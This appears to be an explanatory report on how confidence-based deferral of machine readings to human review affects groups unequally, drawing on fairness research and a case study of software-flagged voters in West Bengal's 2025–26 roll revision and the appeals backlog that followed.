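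| Data | Cases | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as deferral increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photos | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photos | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest tube | Mixed |
| CivilComments | 448,000 comments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
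| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose in all five sets, so anyone who looked only at the average would have thought deferral was working. On MultiNLI, deferring half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

The groups the models did worst on tended to be rare in the training data. Blond men appeared in 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photos, and waterbirds on land in 56 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds. Among the X-rays, the worst group was patients who had fluid around the lung but no device. Doctors may not yet have diagnosed or treated these patients, so the model could have been most useful for them.

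A model that starts out less accurate on one group will unavoidably show some difference between groups, so Jones and colleagues compared each threshold with a benchmark. The benchmark passes the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions as the threshold, but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the invented example, it would pass about 522 of group B's pages, with 98% of them right, instead of 300 with 95% right. The real thresholds did substantially worse than the benchmark on the worst-performing group. The benchmark can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers.

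### Why accuracy can fall as deferral increases

Counterintuitively, a group's accuracy can fall when the model keeps only its most confident answers. Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the confidence score when a prediction is right and its negative when the prediction is wrong. They scale confidence so that it is zero when the model rates the possible answers equally likely.

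At a threshold *τ*, predictions with a margin of at least *τ* are right and pass, those with a margin of −*τ* or less are wrong and pass, and the rest go to a person. If *F*(*m*) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most *m*, the group's selective accuracy is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Raising the threshold removes both right and wrong predictions from the middle of the distribution, so accuracy depends on the predictions left at the two ends. The next table applies the formula to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

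| Average margin | Accuracy without deferral | Accuracy at *τ* = 1 | Coverage at *τ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

When the average margin is −0.25, the model is wrong more often than right, and its most confident answers are wrong even more often than the rest. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, raising the threshold always raises accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and always lowers it if accuracy starts below 50%, as it did for the worst group in CelebA.

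Starting above 50% accuracy doesn't guarantee that a group will improve if its distribution is lopsided. In Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors, so their accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The 50% line doesn't apply directly to transcription, where a model can be wrong in many ways and often gives its wrong readings low scores. The land-record model of Munim and colleagues usually made at least one error in the owners' details, but 98.4% of the few entries that passed the threshold were fully correct. The main concern is groups whose records the model misreads with high confidence, such as people whose rare surnames it keeps replacing with common ones.

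The choice of confidence score also affects which groups a threshold protects. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three vision-language models that classify a photo by comparing it with text descriptions of each class. In one test on Waterbirds, confidence was the gap between the scores of the two best-matching classes. Cutting target coverage from 90% to 70% reduced one model's overall error from 27.9% to 24.6% but raised the error in its worst group from 57.2% to 60.8%. When confidence was the best match's score alone, worst-group error fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.4%.

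Using the best match's score instead of the gap score also spread deferral more evenly across groups. In the main Waterbirds test, at a target coverage of 80%, the group that passed least often was 13 to 22 points below overall coverage with the gap score and 4 to 6 points below with the best match's score, but overall error rose by about two points. On a second set of photos, the same switch raised error in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points. An office therefore can't rely on someone else's results to choose a fairer score.

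Similar coverage across groups also isn't enough to show that a score is good, because adding random noise to a score evens out coverage too. A completely random score would defer cases from every group at the same rate. Sahoo and colleagues therefore check whether a score does better than a noisy version of the original score on coverage and error together.

Deferral worked much better when the model was about equally accurate on every group before any cases were deferred. Jones and colleagues trained models with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the training loss of the group where it is highest. As deferral increased, the worst group's accuracy then rose at about the same rate as the random benchmark's, with small gaps on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. This method requires group labels only during training.

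Two MultiNLI groups seemed to be exceptions, because their accuracy dropped when very few cases passed the threshold. The researchers inspected the 20 most confident cases in those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled. An office that finds confident errors in a small group should check its own transcriptions before concluding that the model is wrong.

None of these experiments used documents. The closest evidence for documents is the variation between villages in the Bangladeshi land registers. Nobody has published selective accuracy by script, religion or income for a system used in offices.

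### Wrong records, long waits and weak review

A confident error that passes the threshold may do the most damage, because nobody is looking for it. The owner may learn of it only when trying to sell the land, and by then other records may depend on the wrong one.

Deferral causes a different harm by delaying decisions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that send difficult queries to a limited number of experts, and uses a penalty for deferral that changes with the length of the queue. Suppose the office can review 90 of group A's pages a day but only 10 of group B's, because only one person there reads group B's script. Group A's 3,600 deferred pages would take 40 working days, and group B's 700 would take 70. The office may also ask people with deferred pages to send more documents or visit in person, which is hardest for those who live far away or have lost their papers.

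*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in lending. Applicants from groups with little credit data are more likely to get uncertain predictions, so a lender that withholds those predictions sends more of these applicants to manual review. There, applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer reviews them.

An institution could also do this deliberately. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions may defer people they would prefer not to serve and use the model's uncertainty as the justification. Recording every change to the threshold, and the reason for it, would make this harder to hide.

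The remaining harm comes from weak review. Suppose reviewers correct 95% of the wrong drafts they see in group A, but only 70% in group B because few staff read the script well. Group A would have about 48 wrong records in 9,000, or 0.5%. Group B would have about 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%, and a person would already have reviewed about 41 of those. Even if the office sent every page in group B to a reviewer, 45 records would still be wrong. A stricter threshold can therefore remove at most a fifth of group B's errors, while a second reviewer who reads the script could remove many more.

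The mix of cases in the review pile may also affect reviewers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained systems on chest X-rays, only 3.21% of which showed a collapsed lung. With a target of deferring 10% of all cases, the systems deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to each sort 150 galaxy images into two types. People whose pile was mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people with a balanced pile. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up. Reviewers who mark drafts as right or wrong also make a two-way choice, so a pile of mostly wrong drafts might affect them similarly, but the study didn't test this.

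Human review also does not necessarily correct a model's unfairness. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides of algorithmic recommendations were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A few decision-makers did better than the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

### Thresholds and deferral rates for each group

The office could set a separate threshold for each group, but as long as the model reads group B's script worse, the office will probably have to choose between equal accuracy and equal waiting. It could raise group B's threshold until the pages that pass are as accurate as group A's, but then fewer than 30% of group B's pages would pass and the queue would grow. Or it could lower the threshold until 60% of group B's pages pass, which would let more errors through.

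Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested small language models on school science questions, with a limit of 10% errors among the answers given. A single threshold exceeded the limit in about one trial in ten. That rose to as many as 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed after they had set the threshold.

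Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty kept two of the models within the limit in all 500 trials. But the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for one and from 69.5% to 47.5% for the other. For a third model, whose confidence scores were less useful, the share fell from 29.4% to 8.4%. Similarly, if a model reads a script badly, nearly every page could be left waiting for review.

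These groups were levels of difficulty, which the researchers defined mainly by the model's confidence, so the exact figures won't carry over to groups of people. The result for the changed mix is more directly useful. If an office sets its threshold on an archive with few old records and then starts scanning an old collection, its overall error rate can exceed the limit even if the model performs as well as before on each kind of record.

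Another approach is to fix the deferral rate for each group. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, look for the most accurate classifier that meets two conditions for every group *s*:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid s) = \alpha_s, \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid s, \text{pass}) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{pass})$$

The office chooses *αₛ*, the share of the group's cases that should pass. The other condition, demographic parity, requires the share of "yes" decisions among passed cases to be the same for every group.

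Schreuder and Chzhen tested the method on about 48,000 US census entries and 1,000 German credit applicants. They grouped people by sex and deferred between 1% and 20% of cases. Imposing demographic parity usually reduces accuracy, but deferring 1% of cases was enough to keep the original accuracy on the German data. The census data required deferring somewhat more.

The method adjusts an existing classifier using only unlabelled cases, which is an advantage where few people can transcribe the script. But the guarantee is weaker for small groups. With two groups and 95% confidence, Schreuder and Chzhen's formula guarantees that a group's deferral rate is within about 8 percentage points of the chosen rate if the group has 1,000 unlabelled cases, and within about 2.4 points if it has 10,000.

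For transcription, only the condition on deferral rates makes sense, because a correctly read name isn't a "yes" or a "no". That condition controls who waits but not how many errors pass. The researchers also assume that whoever handles the deferred cases is accurate and fair, and they warn users not to overlook this. The assumption fails in group B, where reviewers miss 30% of the errors.

Separate thresholds also require the system to know which group a page belongs to when processing it. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that this information is often unavailable. An office usually knows a register's script, region and date from its catalogue, but seldom the owner's religion or income.

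### Showing the draft with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of handling an uncertain prediction. The system can withhold the prediction, so that a person decides unaided, or show it with a yellow flag. They prefer the flag on legal grounds. Under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts people of a particular race, sex or religion at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Withholding predictions is harder to justify because less harmful alternatives exist, including the flag, recalibration and separate thresholds for each group.

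The argument that a flag leads to better decisions is weaker, and Sargeant and colleagues leave the question open. A reviewer may ignore the flag, or treat it as a reason to reject someone the model would have accepted. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a score that predicts reoffending if it came with five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical of a score they have already seen.

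A land office has to decide whether to show the model's draft to the reviewer of a deferred page. Operators in Bangladesh worked about three times faster with drafts than without, so withholding them would lengthen the queue for the people who already wait longest. But a draft can sway how the reviewer reads a faint name. A reasonable compromise is to show the draft but leave out the doubtful name or number, so the reviewer has to read it from the scan. Nobody appears to have tested this for low-resource scripts.

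### Better training data

More training pages from the badly served group could reduce both errors and waiting, which changing the threshold is unlikely to do. If the model read group B as well as it reads group A, with equally good confidence scores, one threshold would serve both. The experiments with group DRO support this, though they used photos, X-rays and short texts.

The few experts who can transcribe group B's pages for training are probably the same people who review them, so the review queue may get longer before it gets shorter. Their reviews can supply some of the training data. The Bangladeshi system, for example, saves both the draft and the reviewer's final version.

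*To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with systems that learn the right answer only for the cases they defer. If an office trains its model only on corrections from deferred pages, the training data leaves out the confident errors on pages that passed, and the model may go on making them. The office should therefore also transcribe a random sample of group B's passed pages.

### How many pages a small group needs

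To claim that at most 1% of a group's passed pages are wrong, the office needs labelled pages from that group. As with the Bangladeshi registers, it needs 299 error-free pages for 95% confidence if it set the threshold in advance, or 775 if it chose the threshold from 120 candidates and applies a Bonferroni correction. The same correction applies when the office tests several groups at once.

These are pages that pass, and only 30% of the pages in group B do. The last column shows how many pages someone would have to label to get enough that pass.

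| What the office wants to certify | Error-free passed pages per group | Labelled pages per group if 30% pass |
|---|---|---|
| One group, one preset threshold | 299 | about 1,000 |
| Ten groups at once, one preset threshold | 528 | 1,760 |
| One group, 120 thresholds tried | 775 | about 2,580 |
| Ten groups at once, 120 thresholds tried | 1,004 | about 3,350 |

Group B has only 1,000 pages. To certify even a preset threshold, the office would need people to transcribe nearly all of them, so the threshold would save no work. Reviewing every page makes more sense, unless many more pages of the same kind are coming.

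A group can also fail the test even when the model is accurate enough. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance that 299 passed pages contain no errors is only 22%. The office could plan to allow one error, but it would then need 473 pages. Because errors cluster, both page counts would have to be higher in practice.

A looser limit needs far fewer pages, with 59 error-free pages for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. Salem and colleagues, who used a 10% limit, set thresholds only for groups with at least 30 labelled cases. When a group can't be certified, their method uses the threshold for the wider group containing it. In a land office, a rare script would then get a threshold based mostly on common scripts, so full review is safer.

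Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if at least 25 of its cases pass the threshold. That is a sensible minimum for a table, but 25 cases are weak evidence of a low error rate. Even if none of them contains an error, the true rate could still be 11%.

### Which groups to check

Whether a threshold appears to treat groups equally can depend on how the office divides people. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies software that predicts pupils' answers and defers about 20% of cases. Deferral rates were between 19% and 22% for every gender category, so a check by gender alone would have missed the difference between school years. Rates were 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

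Checking only broad groups can also hide problems in smaller ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check deferral only for broad groups, and that confidence-based deferral tends to affect small subgroups more. A model might do well on a script overall and on old records overall, but badly on old records in that script.

No office can check every combination. Three scripts, five regions, three periods, three religions and three income bands make 405 groups, and certifying each at the 1% limit would take more than 120,000 error-free passed pages. An office should start by checking script, region and age of record separately, because it has that information and these factors are likely to affect the model's accuracy. It can then add a few combinations it has reason to worry about, such as the oldest registers in the rarest script.

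Religion and income need a different kind of check because they overlap with the others. Suppose a religious minority's land appears mostly in old registers, and the model makes more errors on the minority's records. If the difference disappears when the office compares only old registers, the cause is more likely to be faded ink than the owners' names, and better scans or more training pages from that period may help. The minority still faces more errors overall, so the office should report the difference even after explaining it.

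If the difference remains among documents in the same script and from the same period, names are a likely cause, because a community's names can be rare in the model's training text even when its script isn't. Setting a separate threshold for each script would not fix this.

Offices often have no record of religion or income, and people may have good reasons not to want one. Offices could instead survey a random sample once, with consent, and store the answers apart from the land records. This would be enough to estimate large differences. Using religion to set the threshold itself is riskier. Sargeant and colleagues explain that British law allows almost no defence for treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and a stricter threshold for one religion could fall under that rule if it made people wait longer.

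Public bodies in Britain also have a duty to look for such differences. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that the software was biased.

The office should write down its list of groups before it sees any results. If it checks 20 groups that all meet the target, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will fail by luck. A group that fails the test should go to full review while someone labels a fresh sample of its pages.

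## What happens to people whose records are flagged: the West Bengal voter roll

Sending a doubtful record for human review protects the person it describes only if office staff check it. In December 2025, software flagged about 13.1 million of the roughly 77 million voters in the Indian state of West Bengal, and the voters had to do most of the work of resolving the doubts. The state held an election the following spring. By November 2026, people removed from the roll had filed 2.2 million appeals, and tribunals had decided only a small fraction of them.

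### From paper rolls to a list of suspects

The Election Commission of India announced a "Special Intensive Revision" of voter rolls in June 2025. It began in the state of Bihar and expanded in October to 12 more states and territories, including West Bengal. In this second phase, voters could stay on the roll without showing documents if they could link themselves or a relative to the roll from the previous such revision, which in West Bengal dated from 2002. Gyanesh Kumar, who heads the Commission, presented this as a relief for voters. According to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom, he said "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database."

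The 2002 rolls were paper lists, mostly in Bengali, so checking the links by computer took several steps:

1. The Commission digitised the paper rolls and stored them as tables.
2. Software converted the Bengali entries into English letters.
3. Booth-level officers, who each look after the voters of one polling area, typed in the details from voters' new forms.
4. Matching software compared the new entries with the old ones.

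The first comparison found about 3.2 million "unmapped" voters with no link to the 2002 roll. The Commission then applied a second set of rules to the voters who did have a link, and called the cases it flagged "logical discrepancies". The state's election office released counts for each rule in December, and India's state broadcaster, News On AIR, published them in *Massive Irregularities Found in 2002 West Bengal Voter List During SIR* (2025).

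| Reason for the flag | Voters (millions) | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| Father's name doesn't match | 8.50 | 11.1% |
| More than six voters linked to one person | 2.42 | 3.2% |
| Over 45 but listed as a new voter | 2.07 | 2.7% |
| Gender doesn't match | 1.35 | 1.8% |
| Less than 15 years younger than a parent | 1.20 | 1.6% |
| More than 50 years younger than a parent | 0.88 | 1.1% |
| Less than 40 years younger than a grandparent | 0.33 | 0.4% |

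These add up to 16.7 million flags, more than the 13.1 million people on the Commission's internal list, presumably because one voter could be flagged under several rules. Later counts of people ranged from about 9.5 million at the start of January to the 12.5 million the Supreme Court used later that month and the more than 13.6 million reported by ThePrint, a news site. No single number is final, because the Commission kept adjusting the software during the revision and never explained how it had resolved the cases that disappeared.

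The software used in West Bengal also flagged 23.5 million people in Madhya Pradesh, or 41% of that state's voters. The Reporters' Collective's sources said it had flagged tens of millions more across the other ten states and territories.

### How a digit or a surname becomes a flag

Errors could enter at every step, and the remedy depends on where they entered.

In the best-known case, the economist Amartya Sen, a Nobel laureate, received a notice in January 2026 because the database showed an age gap of less than 15 years between him and his mother. The Wire, an Indian news site, attributes this to the system apparently misreading a Bengali 4 (৪) as a Latin 8. Suppose, for example, that a mother is 50 on the 2002 roll and her son is ৩৪ (34), a gap of 16 years. If the software reads his age as 38, the gap shrinks to 12 and his record is flagged.

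The Commission corrected Sen's record after the story came out. About 1.2 million other voters had the same flag, and nobody knows how many of those flags came from misread digits. The Wire suggests early marriage in tribal districts as another cause. But the rule flags only age gaps of less than 15 years between parent and child, so early marriage explains a flag only if the mother gave birth at 14 or younger, or if the ages on the roll were guesses.

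Names could fail to match even when the software read every letter correctly. Xalxo is a common surname among the Oraon, a tribal community. The Reporters' Collective found that the software converted its Bengali spelling into "Khalkho", which is a fair rendering of the sound but not how most of the community spell the name in English. *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?*, Krishnan's column on the litigation, describes a similar problem with Banerjee, the anglicised form of the Bengali surname Bandopadhyay. Kalyan Banerjee, a lawyer and member of parliament, told the Supreme Court that the two forms had put his son's vote in doubt. The same problem occurs with Chatterjee and Chattopadhyay, and with the abbreviations "Md" for Mohammed and "Sk" for Sheikh.

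Allowing for small spelling differences wouldn't fix this. Changing Xalxo into Khalkho takes four character edits and changing Banerjee into Bandopadhyay takes nine, but changing Sen into Das, a different surname, takes only three. A rule loose enough to match Xalxo with Khalkho would also match many unrelated names. A list of equivalent names, compiled by people who know the communities, would work better. So would comparing names in Bengali script where the voter has supplied them, because this avoids the conversion to English.

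Other flags came from the rules themselves. The Commission defended the limit on the number of voters linked to one person by citing a survey in which the average Indian household had 4.4 members. It took this to mean two or three children per family. But an average is weak evidence of how unusual a family of seven children is, especially among people who were already parents in 2002. According to The Reporters' Collective, the rule counts voters linked to a single ancestor, so seven cousins who named the same grandfather could be flagged even if none of their parents had a large family.

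The rule did find absurd records. *West Bengal SIR shows ‘logical discrepancies’ that defy scientific possibilities* (CDJ Legal News, 2026) reports on a January 2026 affidavit in which the Commission listed two people with more than 200 "children" each and seven with more than 100. But The Wire cites Commission data in which only 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, and only 50 had more than 20. Even if nearly all of the 8,682 had the full 20, they would account for about 180,000 linked voters, less than 8% of the 2.4 million whom the rule flagged. A limit of ten would have caught all the absurd cases without flagging most of the families.

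The last source of error is the 2002 roll. The election office reported "massive irregularities" in it, including wrong names and impossible ages. This supports the Commission's position that many flags were not caused by software alone. It also weakens the case against the voters, because a mismatch with an unreliable list is poor evidence that a voter's claim is false.

### Why nobody can divide up the blame

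The Commission hasn't said whether an OCR engine, a VLM or typists read the old rolls, and it hasn't disclosed the software. A senior official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the quality of the digitisation, and that it could have been 95% accurate or 60%. The newsroom asked the Commission for any audit and got no reply. On 29 December 2025, two days after hearings began, the state's election office wrote to district officials about "sporadic errors" in converting the 2002 rolls, but didn't give an error rate.

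Even good digitisation could have produced millions of flags. Suppose it got 99% of characters right, with errors occurring at random, and the software required an exact match on a 12-character father's name. About 11% of the names would contain an error (1 − 0.99¹²). The actual share of voters flagged for a father's name was also 11%, apparently by coincidence, since real errors cluster and the software may have tolerated small differences.

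Madhya Pradesh's share of flagged voters was more than twice West Bengal's, even though its rolls are in Hindi, whose script most models read better than Bengali. This suggests that the script wasn't the main problem. The rules and the condition of the old rolls probably mattered more, although uneven digitisation could also have produced the difference.

The Commission could have measured the shares by having Bengali readers check the database entries of a few hundred randomly chosen flagged voters against the paper roll. This would have taken a small team a few days.

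### A mismatch rule is not a confidence score

The West Bengal software raised a flag when two records disagreed after they had been read. A false claim would trigger a flag, but so would a digit misread with complete confidence, and the flag did not show which record was wrong. In Bangladesh, by contrast, confidence scores decide which land records get a full review. A low score only sends a clerk back to the scan, and the landowner does not have to be told.

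The sensible first step after such a flag is to check the database entry against the 2002 page, which the office can do easily because it holds the rolls. Instead, voters received notices to come to a hearing with documents.

The Commission had reason to distrust this kind of matching. According to The Reporters' Collective, it told the Supreme Court on 24 November 2025 that its software for finding duplicate voters was unreliable and that many suspected duplicates had turned out not to be duplicates. It had dropped that software in Bihar. The mapping software went into use in West Bengal weeks after the Commission's statement to the court.

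### Four thousand notices a day

By law, each constituency's electoral registration officer decides who belongs on its roll. The Commission told the Supreme Court that these officers signed the notices "after application of mind" and that software didn't generate them automatically.

Two officers, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district, told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people split 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day, they would have less than half a minute for each, which isn't enough time to find a name on a paper roll. A senior official in the state's election office said officers commanded the software to print all the notices for one part of a constituency at a time. The official called it "a question of degree" whether this amounted to applying one's mind.

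Most of these officials spoke anonymously, and the newsroom interviewed only five constituency-level officials and more than a dozen booth-level officers in a state with 294 constituencies. But the totals are consistent with their accounts. The Commission prepared more than 15 million notices, including those for unmapped voters, or about 51,000 per constituency. One officer in another district had issued nearly 50,000, about 45,000 of them for logical discrepancies.

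The Commission at first let staff use their judgement. Under the letter of 29 December, a booth-level officer who found an unmapped voter on the paper roll could phone and tell the voter not to come. This rightly left the checking to staff. The officer in Nadia summoned all unmapped voters anyway, and a booth-level officer in Kolkata delivered every discrepancy notice, even over a single syllable, to avoid taking a risk. Officials may get into trouble for clearing the wrong person, but not for sending a needless notice. Another booth-level officer estimated that half the people summoned from one booth could have stayed at home if the Commission had allowed a review first.

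### Hearings without a decision

Hearings began on 27 December. By 24 January, 3 million people had attended, and 12 million were still waiting with three weeks left before the final roll was due. To finish on time, officers would have had to hear about 570,000 people a day, more than five times their pace until then. In the following days, officers and their deputies rushed through most of the cases, each hearing hundreds a day.

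An official told The Reporters' Collective that there were only 160 hearing centres in mid-January. That month, the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to display the names of flagged voters at village and block offices and to accept their documents there, according to *SIR*, a report in The Pioneer.

The officers holding the hearings often had no power to decide. When The Reporters' Collective visited one district in late January, the button for approving a voter had just disappeared from the registration officer's screen. Files now went to the district magistrate's office and then to observers picked by the state's election office. These observers could block anyone the registration officer had cleared, although the original order had asked them only to check samples of 250 forms.

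A recent engineering graduate in the magistrate's office had the job of confirming each document with whoever had issued it. The graduate was checking 300 to 350 cases a day, roughly one every minute and a half, with no written criteria, only notes made with colleagues. One issuing office replied that a document was probably genuine but that a fire had destroyed its registers, and the graduate didn't know what to do. Neighbouring constituencies accepted different documents for the same kind of discrepancy, so the outcome could depend on where someone lived.

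This system had at least four layers of approval. But for voters with a logical discrepancy, officials had no written procedure for comparing the database with the paper roll, even though several district magistrates had asked for instructions. Reviewers mostly examined the voter's papers, so an error in the office's own data could pass through every layer.

The Commission says that a flag "merely leads to issuance of notice" and that software deleted nobody. It told the court that staff linked records to the old roll by hand, and that anyone wrongly left out would be restored if they showed an extract from the 2002 roll. It also denied that most discrepancies were due to a failure of the algorithm. The claim about deletions is consistent with the reporting, since people made the final decisions, but the reporting contradicts the idea that those people had a real opportunity to disagree with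 the software. The offer to accept an extract also left voters to find and correct the office's mistake.

### Two million appeals

The Supreme Court declined to stop the revision before the election. About 700 judicial officers from three states worked through roughly 6 million claims and objections, an average of about 8,600 each. In March, the Commission set up 19 tribunals, on the court's direction, to hear appeals from the officers' decisions. At a hearing in April, Justice Joymalya Bagchi said the voter was being "sandwiched between authorities", according to The Week's *Supreme Court questions ECI’s SIR framework, flags inconsistencies in Bengal voter revision* (2026).

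The tribunals have been slow. *West Bengal SIR*, Chatterjee's article on the legal news site Bar and Bench, reports figures that the state's election office released after a formal request for information. By 7 August 2026 the tribunals had put or kept 75,443 people on the roll and excluded 7,339, so 91% of decided appeals ended in the voter's favour, but the people restored had already missed the election. Another 3.73 million appeals were still pending.

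By 21 September the number of cases decided had risen to 126,194, according to a Commission affidavit cited in Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026). At the rate since August, about 960 a day, clearing the backlog would take more than ten years. An estimate in the Hindi newspaper Jagran is over 12 years, and the paper reports that the Commission asked for more tribunals and for online hearings.

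Hindustan Times' *Deleted voters’ appeals to get priority, Supreme Court tells Bengal SIR tribunals* (2026) reports that 3.83 million appeals had been filed by November, 2.22 million to restore a name and 1.61 million to remove one. The state's Chief Electoral Officer filed appeals to remove names, which lengthened the queue for the voters that the same office had flagged.

The 91% success rate comes from about 2% of the appeals, which weren't a random sample because the tribunals had taken some cases, such as those of election candidates, ahead of others. It may also include a few appeals against voters already on the roll. A successful appeal to restore a name shows that the person should be on the roll, but not whether a misread digit, a surname or a missing document caused the problem. Even so, if the remaining appeals to restore a name succeeded only half as often, about a million eligible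 people would be off the roll.

Well-known people got faster answers. Sahidullah Munshi, a former judge of the Calcutta High Court, submitted documents twice, including a passport, but was still marked "not found". Officials restored his name after the case became public. In June the Supreme Court ordered an out-of-turn hearing for an advocate who seemed to be a genuine citizen (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Says Advocate Deleted From Roll Seemed To Be Genuine Citizen*). Most of the other 2.2 million people can't rely on the Supreme Court or the newspapers to get their records corrected.

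### What the Supreme Court has and hasn't decided

The court upheld the revision in Bihar, but that revision didn't initially use the "logical discrepancy" category. On 28 October 2026 the judges said they had allowed the category in West Bengal only as an interim measure and had not ruled on whether it was legal. Roy reports in *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR* that they were responding to the Commission's lawyer, who had argued that the court had examined and upheld every step. Jain (2026) reports in *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement* that the judges also asked how someone already on the old list could be a discrepancy at all.

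That hearing was about Delhi, where people left off the draft roll had to apply as if they had never voted before. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court questions Election Commission on use of Form 6* (2026) reports that the judges urged the Commission to contact such people itself. This would move some of the burden back to the Commission, but the judges' remark was not an order.

On 23 November the court issued an order for West Bengal. According to Roy's *West Bengal SIR*, the tribunals must hear deleted voters first and may defer the appeals against people still on the roll, and the Commission must add tribunals and find better premises for them. Appeals from Kolkata come first because the city has municipal elections ahead. Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners, had asked the judges to consider letting people with pending appeals vote in those elections, but the judges offered priority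 instead.

Deferring the appeals against inclusion removes 42% of the cases from the queue, but at September's pace the tribunals would still need more than six years to clear the other 2.2 million.

Bhushan told the court that deleted voters could also have trouble getting subsidised food rations. Reports of the judges' response differ. The Pioneer's *SC directs ECI to increase strength of West Bengal SIR tribunals* reports that they said such complaints belonged in the High Court, while Jagran reports that they asked the state government for a reply.

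It isn't clear whether the exclusions changed the election result. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, won by a wide margin, and *SIR and the BJP's Bengal Majority* (Ray, 2026) mentions several other possible reasons, including perceived corruption under the previous state government. The news site Moneylife reported that Justice Bagchi indicated the court would look at a result only if the number of excluded voters was large compared with the winning margin. That test protects the election result but doesn't help an eligible person whose vote wouldn't have changed it.

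### Who was flagged

Deferral can affect some groups more than others even when nobody intends it, and several analyses suggest that it did here. None is complete, because the Commission hasn't published the flags with the details a complete one would need.

The Wire compared the Commission's figures for each district with the district's demographics. The share of voters flagged for more than six linked voters rose with the Muslim share of the district, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation between tribal population and the flag for parents who seemed too young was 0.64. Both correlations are strong, but West Bengal has only about two dozen districts, and a pattern among districts doesn't prove that the flagged people in them were Muslim or tribal.

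The Sabar Institute, a research group, looked at individual voters in five polling booths in Bhabanipore, a constituency in Kolkata. In one booth, Muslims made up 11% of the people whom officers had marked as absent, moved or dead after visiting homes, but 72% of those with logical discrepancies. The Reporters’ Collective reports the same trend in all five. The two lists in each comparison come from the same booth, so differences between neighbourhoods can't explain the gap. However, five booths in one constituency can't represent a state with tens of thousands.

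The institute's later analysis covers far more people: the 2.7 million voters whose cases had gone to adjudication. Scroll's *Muslims accounted for 70% of 27 lakh voters under adjudication* (July 2026) reported that 70% of them were Muslim, more than two and a half times the Muslim share of the state's population at the 2011 census (about 27%). Indian voter rolls don't record religion, so researchers usually have to infer it from names, which introduces some error but hardly enough to explain a difference of that size. Women made up 51% of the group, close to their share of the electorate, so on this evidence the process didn't single them out.

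There is no comparable count of individual tribal voters. The Wire found that mismatched fathers' names were concentrated in two areas, the Muslim-majority districts of Malda and Uttar Dinajpur and the hill and tribal districts of the north. In the north, people may use clan names such as Subba and Limbu interchangeably, or spell the same name as both Tshering and Shering. Among Muslims, honorifics such as Begum and Khatun appear on some of a person's documents and not on others. Software that relies on fixed surnames will flag such people more often, whatever its designers intended.

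The choice of rule also changed who came under suspicion. In the first check, only about 2% of voters in the Muslim-majority districts of Murshidabad and Malda had no link to the 2002 roll, compared with nearly 10% in areas where many voters are Matua, a mostly Hindu community with roots in what is now Bangladesh. The Commission's second set of rules then shifted suspicion towards voters in Muslim-majority districts.

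The Commission rejected its opponents' claims that the flags mainly affected women and minorities. The Sabar Institute's figure for women supports the Commission's position. The evidence on Muslims strongly contradicts it, although that evidence shows unequal effects and not a motive. The Commission could have compared flag rates by district before sending any notices. The rule on linked voters flagged people in some districts at three times the statewide rate, and the Commission should have sent it back for correction.

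### Putting the work on the office

Much of this harm came from making the voter act first. A flagged voter had to receive a notice, travel, find documents and wait, while the office could leave its own error uncorrected. An office that uses software to find doubtful records should have to show that the error isn't its own before it asks the person for anything. Here that would have meant having someone who reads Bengali check the entry on the 2002 roll, and dropping the flag if the database was wrong or the two names were known variants.

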